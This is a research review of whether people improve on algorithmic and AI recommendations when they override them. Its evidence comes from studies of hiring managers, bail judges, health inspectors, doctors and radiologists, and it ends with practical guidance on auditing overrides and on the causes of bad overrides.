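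Some managers might still have made many exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons may make the exceptions look slightly worse than they were, because the passed-over applicants whom the firm eventually hired may have been better than those it never hired.

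Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Six of the firms recorded hourly output, covering 62,427 workers. Those hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could be chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks, so the managers can't have gained much speed in return for shorter stays.

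A more serious gap is that the data record hires but not job offers. A manager who offers jobs to every green applicant and hires a yellow only after greens decline will appear to have made exceptions. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, though some greens there may have declined too. The firms also didn't assign discretion at random. Every manager had it, so the study compares managers who used it a lot with managers who used it a little, and doesn't show what would have happened if the firms had taken it away. The work was also simple and solitary, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

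### Bail judges and a points table

Angelova and colleagues compared judges directly with the points table they were overriding. Their data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The table scored each defendant and recommended jail for about 16 per cent. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. They released 83 per cent of defendants, and the table would have released about 84 per cent, so the overrides mainly changed who went to jail.

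A same-rate comparison requires knowing how often defendants below a given score would miss court or be arrested again if the court released all of them. Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct. If one judge released everyone below that score, her cases would show the misconduct rate, because this court, like New York's, assigns cases according to who is on shift. Many judges come close to releasing everyone, so the researchers plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and read off the misconduct rate at 100 per cent release. The estimated rate was 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the table recommended releasing. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the table's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

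In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. After allowing for chance, they estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the table and 10 per cent did better. They also estimated that 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they repeated the 90 and 10 per cent figures and described most judges' overrides as no better than random.

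The comparison with a lottery is the less certain of the two. Of the people judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If the true rate for all defendants is 14.7 per cent, as estimated, about 9 per cent of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were jailing safer people than they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the true rate were 16.7 per cent, the figure for those jailed would be about 21 per cent, and the average judge would have done better than the lottery.

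The comparison with the table depends less on how far the line extends. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the least favourable assumption about everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the table. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges' wish to prevent the most serious crimes therefore doesn't explain the gap.

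The differences between judges were also fairly stable. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If one judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point further above the table's than another judge's did, the first judge's rate in the later half was, on average, 0.69 points further above it.

Judges in this study who overrode more often did no worse than the others, so a court can't identify its good judges by counting their overrides. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions had worse results.

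### What the better judges did differently

A single judge's record contains too much chance variation to show reliably whether that judge beats the table. Angelova and colleagues therefore separated judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the table from everyone else. The stronger group probably includes some judges who don't beat the table, but its average misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the table's. The weaker group's rate was 3.5 points above the table's.

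The weaker and stronger judges overrode equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts used in the table. The researchers fitted a model to each group's past decisions, using only those facts, to see how the judges would have done if they had followed their own habits consistently. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the table. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their habits, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests that private information helped them. The weaker judges' result matches that of the experts in the 1970 study that Kuncel and colleagues describe.

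Most of that information was in a written report. Judges in this city usually decide from the report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. The report includes facts that the table leaves out, such as the defendant's address and any warnings from pretrial staff. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning on file, although both facts did predict misconduct. Since these facts were already in writing, the city could have tested adding them to the table.

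When Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges, weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic facts, especially race, while stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money. For defendants with the same score, weaker judges also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often, while stronger judges imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often and supervision 12.8 points more often. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it better.

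Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking events. Some judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the defendants who came next. Over the following four shifts, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions mainly affected people the table rated as low risk and non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 percentage points. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

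Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. No other background fact, including years of experience, predicted which group a judge belonged to.

### Inspectors who skipped the models' choices

A judge who overrides a model in a bail case usually rejects its advice about the defendant. Staff can also override a model by working through a list in their own order rather than the model's. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a large American city whose health inspectors had to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only 40 per cent of them. The detailed figures come from a preliminary draft of the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

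For eight weeks in early 2016, the city tried two models for choosing restaurants to inspect. One ranked them by average number of past violations. The other combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp in a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Inspectors first listed restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city then added the models' top choices to each inspector's list, shuffled the combined list, and asked the inspector to work down it. It told inspectors that the additions came from data, but did not mention an algorithm.

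The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20. A minor violation counts for 1 point and a serious one, such as poor refrigeration, for 5.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Model with Yelp data only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Past-violations model only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |

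The places the models chose had about one additional serious violation each, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the overrides reduced the points found per visit. The inspectors made about 227 visits to restaurants in the table and found 8.0 points per visit. If they had made the same number of visits without favouring their own choices, they would have found about 8.8. If they had visited all the models' choices first, they would have found about 11.3. Both estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the similar ones they visited, which is not known. Inspectors visited only about 57 restaurants that the models alone had picked, and they may have chosen the worst of those.

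When the city later asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, they most often said that it ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that one of the models' choices was often closer to inspectors than the restaurant they visited next. Inspectors also had not clearly favoured restaurants that were more overdue, were more popular or had more serious violations. They may instead have been relying on old rules of thumb, such as checking seafood restaurants and long-established businesses. In the published version, Kim and colleagues give inspectors slightly more credit, concluding that they overrode the models partly to serve the department's other goals, but without improving results.

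The city had asked inspectors for the order in which they intended to visit restaurants, not for a forecast of violations, so some of the gap between their choices and the models' may reflect convenience instead of poor prediction. Recorded violations are also an imperfect target for the models. A restaurant may have a long record because a strict inspector used to visit it, and a model trained on such records will partly predict inspectors' strictness.

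### Doctors who departed from a stroke guideline

Research on the heart condition atrial fibrillation first seemed to give the same result as the other three studies, and then largely reversed it. The condition makes strokes about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents roughly two-thirds of those strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Since 2006, guidelines have recommended that doctors use a points table called CHADS2 to choose which patients to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

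Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the American health system for military veterans. They searched doctors' notes for the first mention of CHADS2 to establish when each doctor knew of it. Doctors who knew of CHADS2 still departed from the guideline in more than 40 per cent of cases.

The researchers couldn't observe how a patient would have done under the other choice, so they used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin helps different kinds of patient. In a 2021 revision, they concluded that doctors' choices of whom to treat were about as good as random selection. Treating the same number of patients strictly in order of their scores would have prevented 18 per cent more strokes for each bleed caused.

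That calculation assumed that warfarin causes the same amount of bleeding in every patient, because the trials hadn't clearly shown any differences. In a set of conference slides, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if patients do differ. Patients who gain most from warfarin also tend to have the highest risk of bleeding without it. An invented example shows why that matters.

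| Per 100 patients | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes that warfarin prevents | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds without warfarin | 8 | 2 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed, if warfarin adds 4 bleeds in either group | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Strokes prevented per extra bleed, if warfarin doubles bleeding | 0.75 | 1.5 |

If warfarin adds the same number of bleeds among high-score and low-score patients, doctors should treat high-score patients first, as the guideline recommends. If it doubles each patient's risk of bleeding, they should treat low-score patients first.

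The evaluation of real doctors, whose performance the researchers simulated from a model of their past choices, depends on the same assumption. If the bleeding that warfarin causes is unrelated to its benefit, none of the doctors does better than CHADS2. If it is proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90 per cent do better, and following the guideline strictly can be worse than choosing patients at random. The trials can't show which assumption is right, partly because their patients were at much lower risk of bleeding than the veterans were. Doctors did seem to consider bleeding risk when choosing whom to treat.

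CHADS2 predicts strokes, but the decision to prescribe warfarin also depends on the risk of bleeding, which makes bleeding an omitted payoff. Without a measure of differences in bleeding, the researchers couldn't distinguish a doctor who withheld warfarin from a frail patient to avoid bleeding from one who predicted strokes poorly. The bail study is less exposed to this problem because the law there gives judges a narrow aim, and the hiring study is less exposed because some firms recorded workers' output as well as how long they stayed.

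### Auditing an organisation's own overrides

Hoffman and colleagues point out that many firms already have the data to run a study like theirs. An organisation that wants to run one should first write down which outcomes matter, including harms that its model doesn't predict, and then log every case, whether or not anyone overrides the model.

The log should record the prediction and the recommendation separately, because a recommendation can change decisions on its own, as Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. It should also record whether the person looked at the recommendation. In one inspection department that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, 39 per cent of 36 inspectors never used the models' advice, so their choices are weak evidence of how well people can tell when a model is wrong.

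Several people may be able to override the same recommendation. Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight American jurisdictions, found that both judges and pretrial officers can do so. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers proposed overrides in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always towards detention. If the log shows only the final decision, a judge may be blamed or credited for an override that an officer proposed. The log should also include attempted overrides that failed, such as job offers that applicants turned down.

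When staff override a recommendation, they should choose a reason from a short list and can add a note if they wish. The organisation can then check the reasons against its records, as Glaeser and colleagues did with distance. If overrides for one reason usually turn out well, the fact behind it may belong in the model, and if they usually turn out badly, staff need to be told. Where time allows, staff can also record their own choice before they see the recommendation, as the inspectors did, which shows what they would have done without it.

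The next step is to compare staff with the model at the same rate. This works best when cases reach staff by rota, as in the bail court. If managers give the hardest cases to their best people, those people will look worse than they are. Where outcomes are missing, the organisation should calculate the result under both favourable and unfavourable assumptions. Under such assumptions about everyone in jail, the share of bail judges doing worse than the table could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Extending a line across judges narrowed that range.

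An audit can reveal more about groups than about individuals. The average judge in the bail study had about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. At a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, chance alone would typically shift that judge's rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is large compared with an average gap of 2.4. An organisation should therefore start by comparing types of case and types of reason. Before acting on one person's results, it should check that they recur in a second batch of cases.

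The most reliable way to measure the effect of overrides is to have a computer randomly choose, after someone enters an override, whether the override or the model's original recommendation takes effect. Staff disagreed with the model in both sets of cases, so any difference in results beyond chance is the effect of overriding. In hiring, this also shows how some of the applicants whom staff would have passed over do in the job. The method requires many cases. If half of a firm's new workers leave within three months when overrides stand, and following the model would reduce this to 45 per cent, the firm would need nearly 1,600 overrides in each set to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

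Drawing lots is acceptable only if both options are lawful and reasonably safe. A court can't jail people by lottery, so a study there has to rely on the chance assignment of cases to judges. A hospital would need ethical approval and should exclude any patient a doctor believes the recommendation would endanger. Staff may also override more casually if they know their decision might not take effect. Restaurant inspections are a much easier place to start, since a city that can't visit every restaurant on time already makes some wait.

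## Testing whether a person improves on a strong AI system

The judges, managers and inspectors in the workplace studies overrode points tables and other fairly simple models. Most of the evidence on stronger AI systems comes from experiments. Researchers choose cases for which they already have an answer, so selective labels are less of a problem, and they decide who sees the AI's advice. But an experiment can show whether people improve on an AI system only if it measures the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's advice.

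### Why a missing arm matters

Suppose that doctors get 60 per cent of diagnoses right on their own and 70 per cent right with help from an AI system. The system has helped the doctors, but whether they improve on it depends on how accurate it is alone. If the AI alone is right 65 per cent of the time, the doctors' overrides add 5 points, and if it is right 80 per cent of the time, they subtract 10. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without testing the AI alone. If they don't also test unaided doctors, they can show that doctors with AI help do worse than the AI alone, but not whether those doctors would have done even worse without help.

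*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" for cases where they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. A hospital that must by law have a doctor make the final decision may need to know only about augmentation. If the hospital could follow the AI instead, it also needs to know whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

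Researchers often don't compare people working with AI against the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results on people working with generative AI, and only 171 (9 per cent) came with a result for the AI alone.

### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments had the three arms. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of individual scores, a measure called g. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23, with a margin of error from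 0.07 to 0.39.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from experiments that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

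| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the AI's advice but would have gained 18 by copying it every time. With the birds, they corrected far more of the AI's errors than they added of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. This skill would matter in most of the systems they studied, since more than 95 per cent left the final decision to a person. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compares different tasks and doesn't follow the same people as their AI improves.

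The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better partner from the results themselves, so where people and AI are about equally good, one will score higher by chance and set the benchmark too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when they accept or override a recommendation. When people had to create something, such as text or an image, combinations gained 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

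The 2026 update covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier one, but the results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but the experiments in which they divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

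Some recent experiments did find synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of making stock decisions, all using suggestions from a standard stock-control algorithm. In the first, a person decided; in the second, a language model decided; and in the third, a person decided with advice from the language model. The third scored 0.534, about 10 per cent above the better of the other two. The gain is very unlikely to be due to which people took part, but the experiment used only three stock-control problems.

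*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and an AI that were about equally accurate on their own. On 122 test questions, each of three ways of combining them did better than either alone, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Equally good partners have the most to gain from each other if they make different mistakes.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

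In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's predictions, some with the patient's history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

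CheXpert's predictions alone were closer to the specialists' readings than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists were. It scored 0.85 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.71 for the New York bail model. A formula combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own assessments 18 per cent closer to them, but on average came no closer to the specialists' answers. Seeing the patient's history brought their assessments 4 per cent closer to those answers. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

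Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, and harmed those who would have been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists updated their opinions. They worked with odds, so a 30 per cent chance is odds of 3 to 7, and measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how many times likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. The model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour was roughly

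log(new odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Someone combining two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of nearly 1 but the AI's prediction only about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

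A hypothetical case shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's scan and estimates a 30 per cent chance that the patient has it. The AI, using only the same shadow, also estimates 30 per cent, so the radiologist should stay at 30 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will instead count the shadow twice and raise the estimate, because 30 per cent is well above the 10 per cent average. Giving full weight to both assessments would raise it to 62 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, it rises to about 40 per cent, so giving the AI too little weight limits the error from double counting.

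Underweighting alone can't make a radiologist's assessment worse, because it moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can, because it may move the estimate in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this could happen in 22.5 per cent of assessments, and the AI's help made those worse. Its help also slightly worsened another 52.4 per cent, where double counting pushed the estimate the right way but too strongly. In the remaining 25.1 per cent, double counting pushed the estimate the right way without overshooting, and the improvement from the AI's help roughly cancelled the harm elsewhere.

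Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a patient was clear, even though a fear of malpractice claims could have made them unwilling to do so. Another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people gave an AI's advice too little weight. Its estimates suggest that they gave more weight to an AI they thought was more accurate.

If people are bad at combining an AI's advice with their own judgement, a hospital may do better to divide cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, with a radiologist's reading priced at $10. When they valued the harm of a missed case at less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. As that value rose, radiologists took up to 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists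 had combined the evidence perfectly, far more cases would have gone to them with the AI's prediction.

One way to divide cases is to show people only the AI's high-confidence predictions. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in Britain. A model's predictions are often less certain for groups that are scarce in its data, so members of those groups would more often get slower and less consistent decisions from unaided staff. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but accept that nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions.

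The radiology results may not apply to newer systems. CheXpert is an academic model from 2019 that reads only images, and Agarwal and colleagues say that generative AI may be different. The participants saw only 50 examples beforehand, so they had little time to learn when to trust CheXpert. Training or long experience might teach them to combine the evidence better. The specialists who set the standard had each patient's history, which made the test harder for the AI.

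### Language models in diagnosis

Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system in the ALLIANCE trial, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). In the trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult cases in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for supporting diagnosis, and the other used conventional search tools.

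| Help available | First choice right before help | First choice right after help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The AI group took less than half as long as the other group, saving nearly two minutes per case, with no measurable difference in accuracy. That is a real benefit to a busy hospital, although Yesil Science treats the result as a warning about quick, confident mistakes. Both groups improved by 11 or 12 points, but this may not be due to the tools, since physicians might have improved just by thinking about each case again.

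The trial compares two kinds of help and has no result for Prof. Valmed alone, so it can't show whether the physicians' overrides did harm. If the system alone would have been right in 60 per cent of cases, the physicians lost most of its value by overriding it, but if it would have been right in 30 per cent, they had little to gain by following it.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a much larger gap between doctors and AI. It describes MAI-DxO, a system that works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate the results. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical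 emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (박, 2026), the hard set contained 304 cases, and physicians without textbooks or internet searches got only 22 per cent of them right. The report also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, not generalists. This objection weakens the comparison on the hard cases more than the one on emergencies.

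These figures compare each side working alone, so they don't show what physicians would have done after seeing MAI-DxO's answer. Overrides could add at most 17 points on the hard cases and 20 on the emergencies, and only if physicians corrected every error and spoiled no correct answers. By the break-even rule, overrides help only if physicians correct more answers than they spoil. The pooled experiments suggest that people find this hardest when the AI is much stronger than they are.

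A simulation also removes much of a doctor's private information. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to comparisons based on written summaries because a physician at the bedside can see a patient grimace, hear laboured breathing and feel a rigid abdomen. The 47-point gap might therefore not carry over to a ward, but it wouldn't necessarily close, since bedside signs add noise as well as information. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft's planned research with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will involve real patients and could include physicians who see the system's answer before they decide.

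### Rejecting good advice

People lose accuracy with a strong AI if they reject too many of its correct answers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues examined this by asking 373 people to judge whether written statements were true. The statements described events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. An AI's verdict appeared beside each one, on a scale from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to +50 (very confident it was true), and participants answered on the same scale.

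The AI was fictitious. The researchers knew which statements were true, and produced verdicts that were right 89 per cent of the time for one group of participants and 54 per cent for the other. Participants saw examples that reflected their AI's accuracy. The experiment therefore tests how people use good advice, and doesn't show that a lie detector this good exists. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of real AI lie detectors at between 60 and 90 per cent and say they often fail on new kinds of statement.

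Participants with the accurate AI would have done better by copying it. On the ranking measure used for the bail model and CheXpert, the AI scored 0.90 and participants scored 0.76. The weak AI scored 0.54 and participants with it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

When either AI called a statement a lie, participants moved its verdict by an average of 19 points towards "true". When it called a statement true, they moved it only 5 points towards "lie". People might reasonably think it worse to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar, which would make the harm of a false accusation an omitted payoff. But reluctance to accuse can't easily explain the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.76, because the ranking measure depends only on the order of the answers, and softening every verdict by the same amount wouldn't change that order. Participants who thought they were better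 than the AI at spotting lies also departed from it more.

Loconte and colleagues emphasise that people departed furthest from the AI's most confident verdicts, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Someone who ignores the AI and answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from its most confident verdicts, because those are the most extreme. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one, and participants had no reason to trust it more.

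The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show whether the accurate AI helped. It probably did, because earlier research found that people without special methods detect lies at about chance level. Loconte and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment in which Bennett Kleinberg and Verschuere let people overrule or adjust the judgements of a lie detector that was right 69 per cent of the time. The final decisions were no better than chance.

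### Following bad advice

People can also fail by accepting an AI's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's classifications were worthless. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

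The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the best policy was to treat everyone. Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. This left about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, about five of whom would have recovered only with the drug. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other group, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

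In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, though the correct rating was zero for both. The AI's labels can explain the gap between the ratings, but not why the lower one was so high. Vinas and colleagues attribute that to the familiar illusion of crediting a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

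Physicians who followed the labels also missed some of the evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and so saw how only six or seven such patients did without the drug. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that here the physicians' own choices limited the evidence they saw.

The physicians' trust in the AI wasn't unreasonable at first. They had no experience of the disease, knew only the AI's label for each patient, and had no information about whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an established system is often sensible and that real cases provide more information. They argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' minds, at least by the time the physicians rated the drug. Physicians who described the AI as more reliable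 did not follow its labels significantly more.

The experiments also do not show that AI was the cause. They included neither a group without labels nor a group whose labels came from a person. The same researchers had already found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users without describing the labels as AI-generated, so physicians might defer to any official-looking classification.

Each of these two designs could reveal mainly one kind of failure. People lose most by rejecting an AI's answers when it is right 89 per cent of the time, and they can lose only by following its labels when those labels are worthless. Neither result shows which failure is more common in the workplace, and the same person could be prone to both.

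Records from real use are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI system that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off, perhaps because they had learned when it was right or perhaps because they had stopped checking. They accepted its negative findings more readily than its positive ones, but follow-up scans were more likely to support them when they overrode a negative finding and diagnosed a clot than when they rejected a positive one. Radiologists who trust the AI's negative findings too readily may therefore be failing to make some of their most useful corrections, though follow-up scans are only a partial check because not every patient has one.

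An organisation that tests its own staff should therefore count both the wrong recommendations they accept and the correct ones they reject. Otherwise, someone could score perfectly on the first count by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything. AI errors should appear in the test cases about as often as they do in ordinary work, because people who see an error every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than usual.

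## Finding out why overrides go wrong

An audit can show that overrides do harm without showing why people make them. Suppose two shop managers each reject a third of a model's pricing recommendations, and both lose money by doing so. One stopped trusting the model after it badly misjudged demand for coats. The other thinks its forecasts are fine but wants to empty the stockroom, which the model wasn't built to do. The first manager needs a reason to use the model again, while the second needs a different goal or a different model.

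Each likely cause of bad overrides leaves evidence in an organisation's records. This evidence narrows down the explanation but doesn't always settle it, because different causes can leave similar evidence and the same person may have several reasons for overriding.

### Losing trust after a mistake

People often forgive mistakes by a person that would put them off a model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. In four of the experiments, participants were first shown the results of their own practice forecasts, the model's results, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would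 depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the forecasts about students, and nearly twice as large in those about airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the person's results, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than participants who had not seen its results, though in one of the four experiments that difference could be due to chance.

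Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors generally didn't lower their confidence in that person. The errors were easy to notice. In the first experiment, a forecast earned a dollar if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the average bonuses imply that the model did this about 18 per cent of the time and people about 14 per cent. Participants had good reason to think the model was poor, but no good reason to prefer a person who was slightly worse.

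Other research seems to show the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them a second estimate and let them revise their guess. Participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the second estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the estimate was an average of 415 people's guesses.

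The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments too, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly divided. People may therefore trust a model at first and lose that trust once they see it make mistakes. "Appreciation" also doesn't mean that people gave the algorithm enough weight. Someone who receives one stranger's guess usually does best to move about halfway towards it, and they should move further towards an average of 415 guesses, which in this case was only a pound out.

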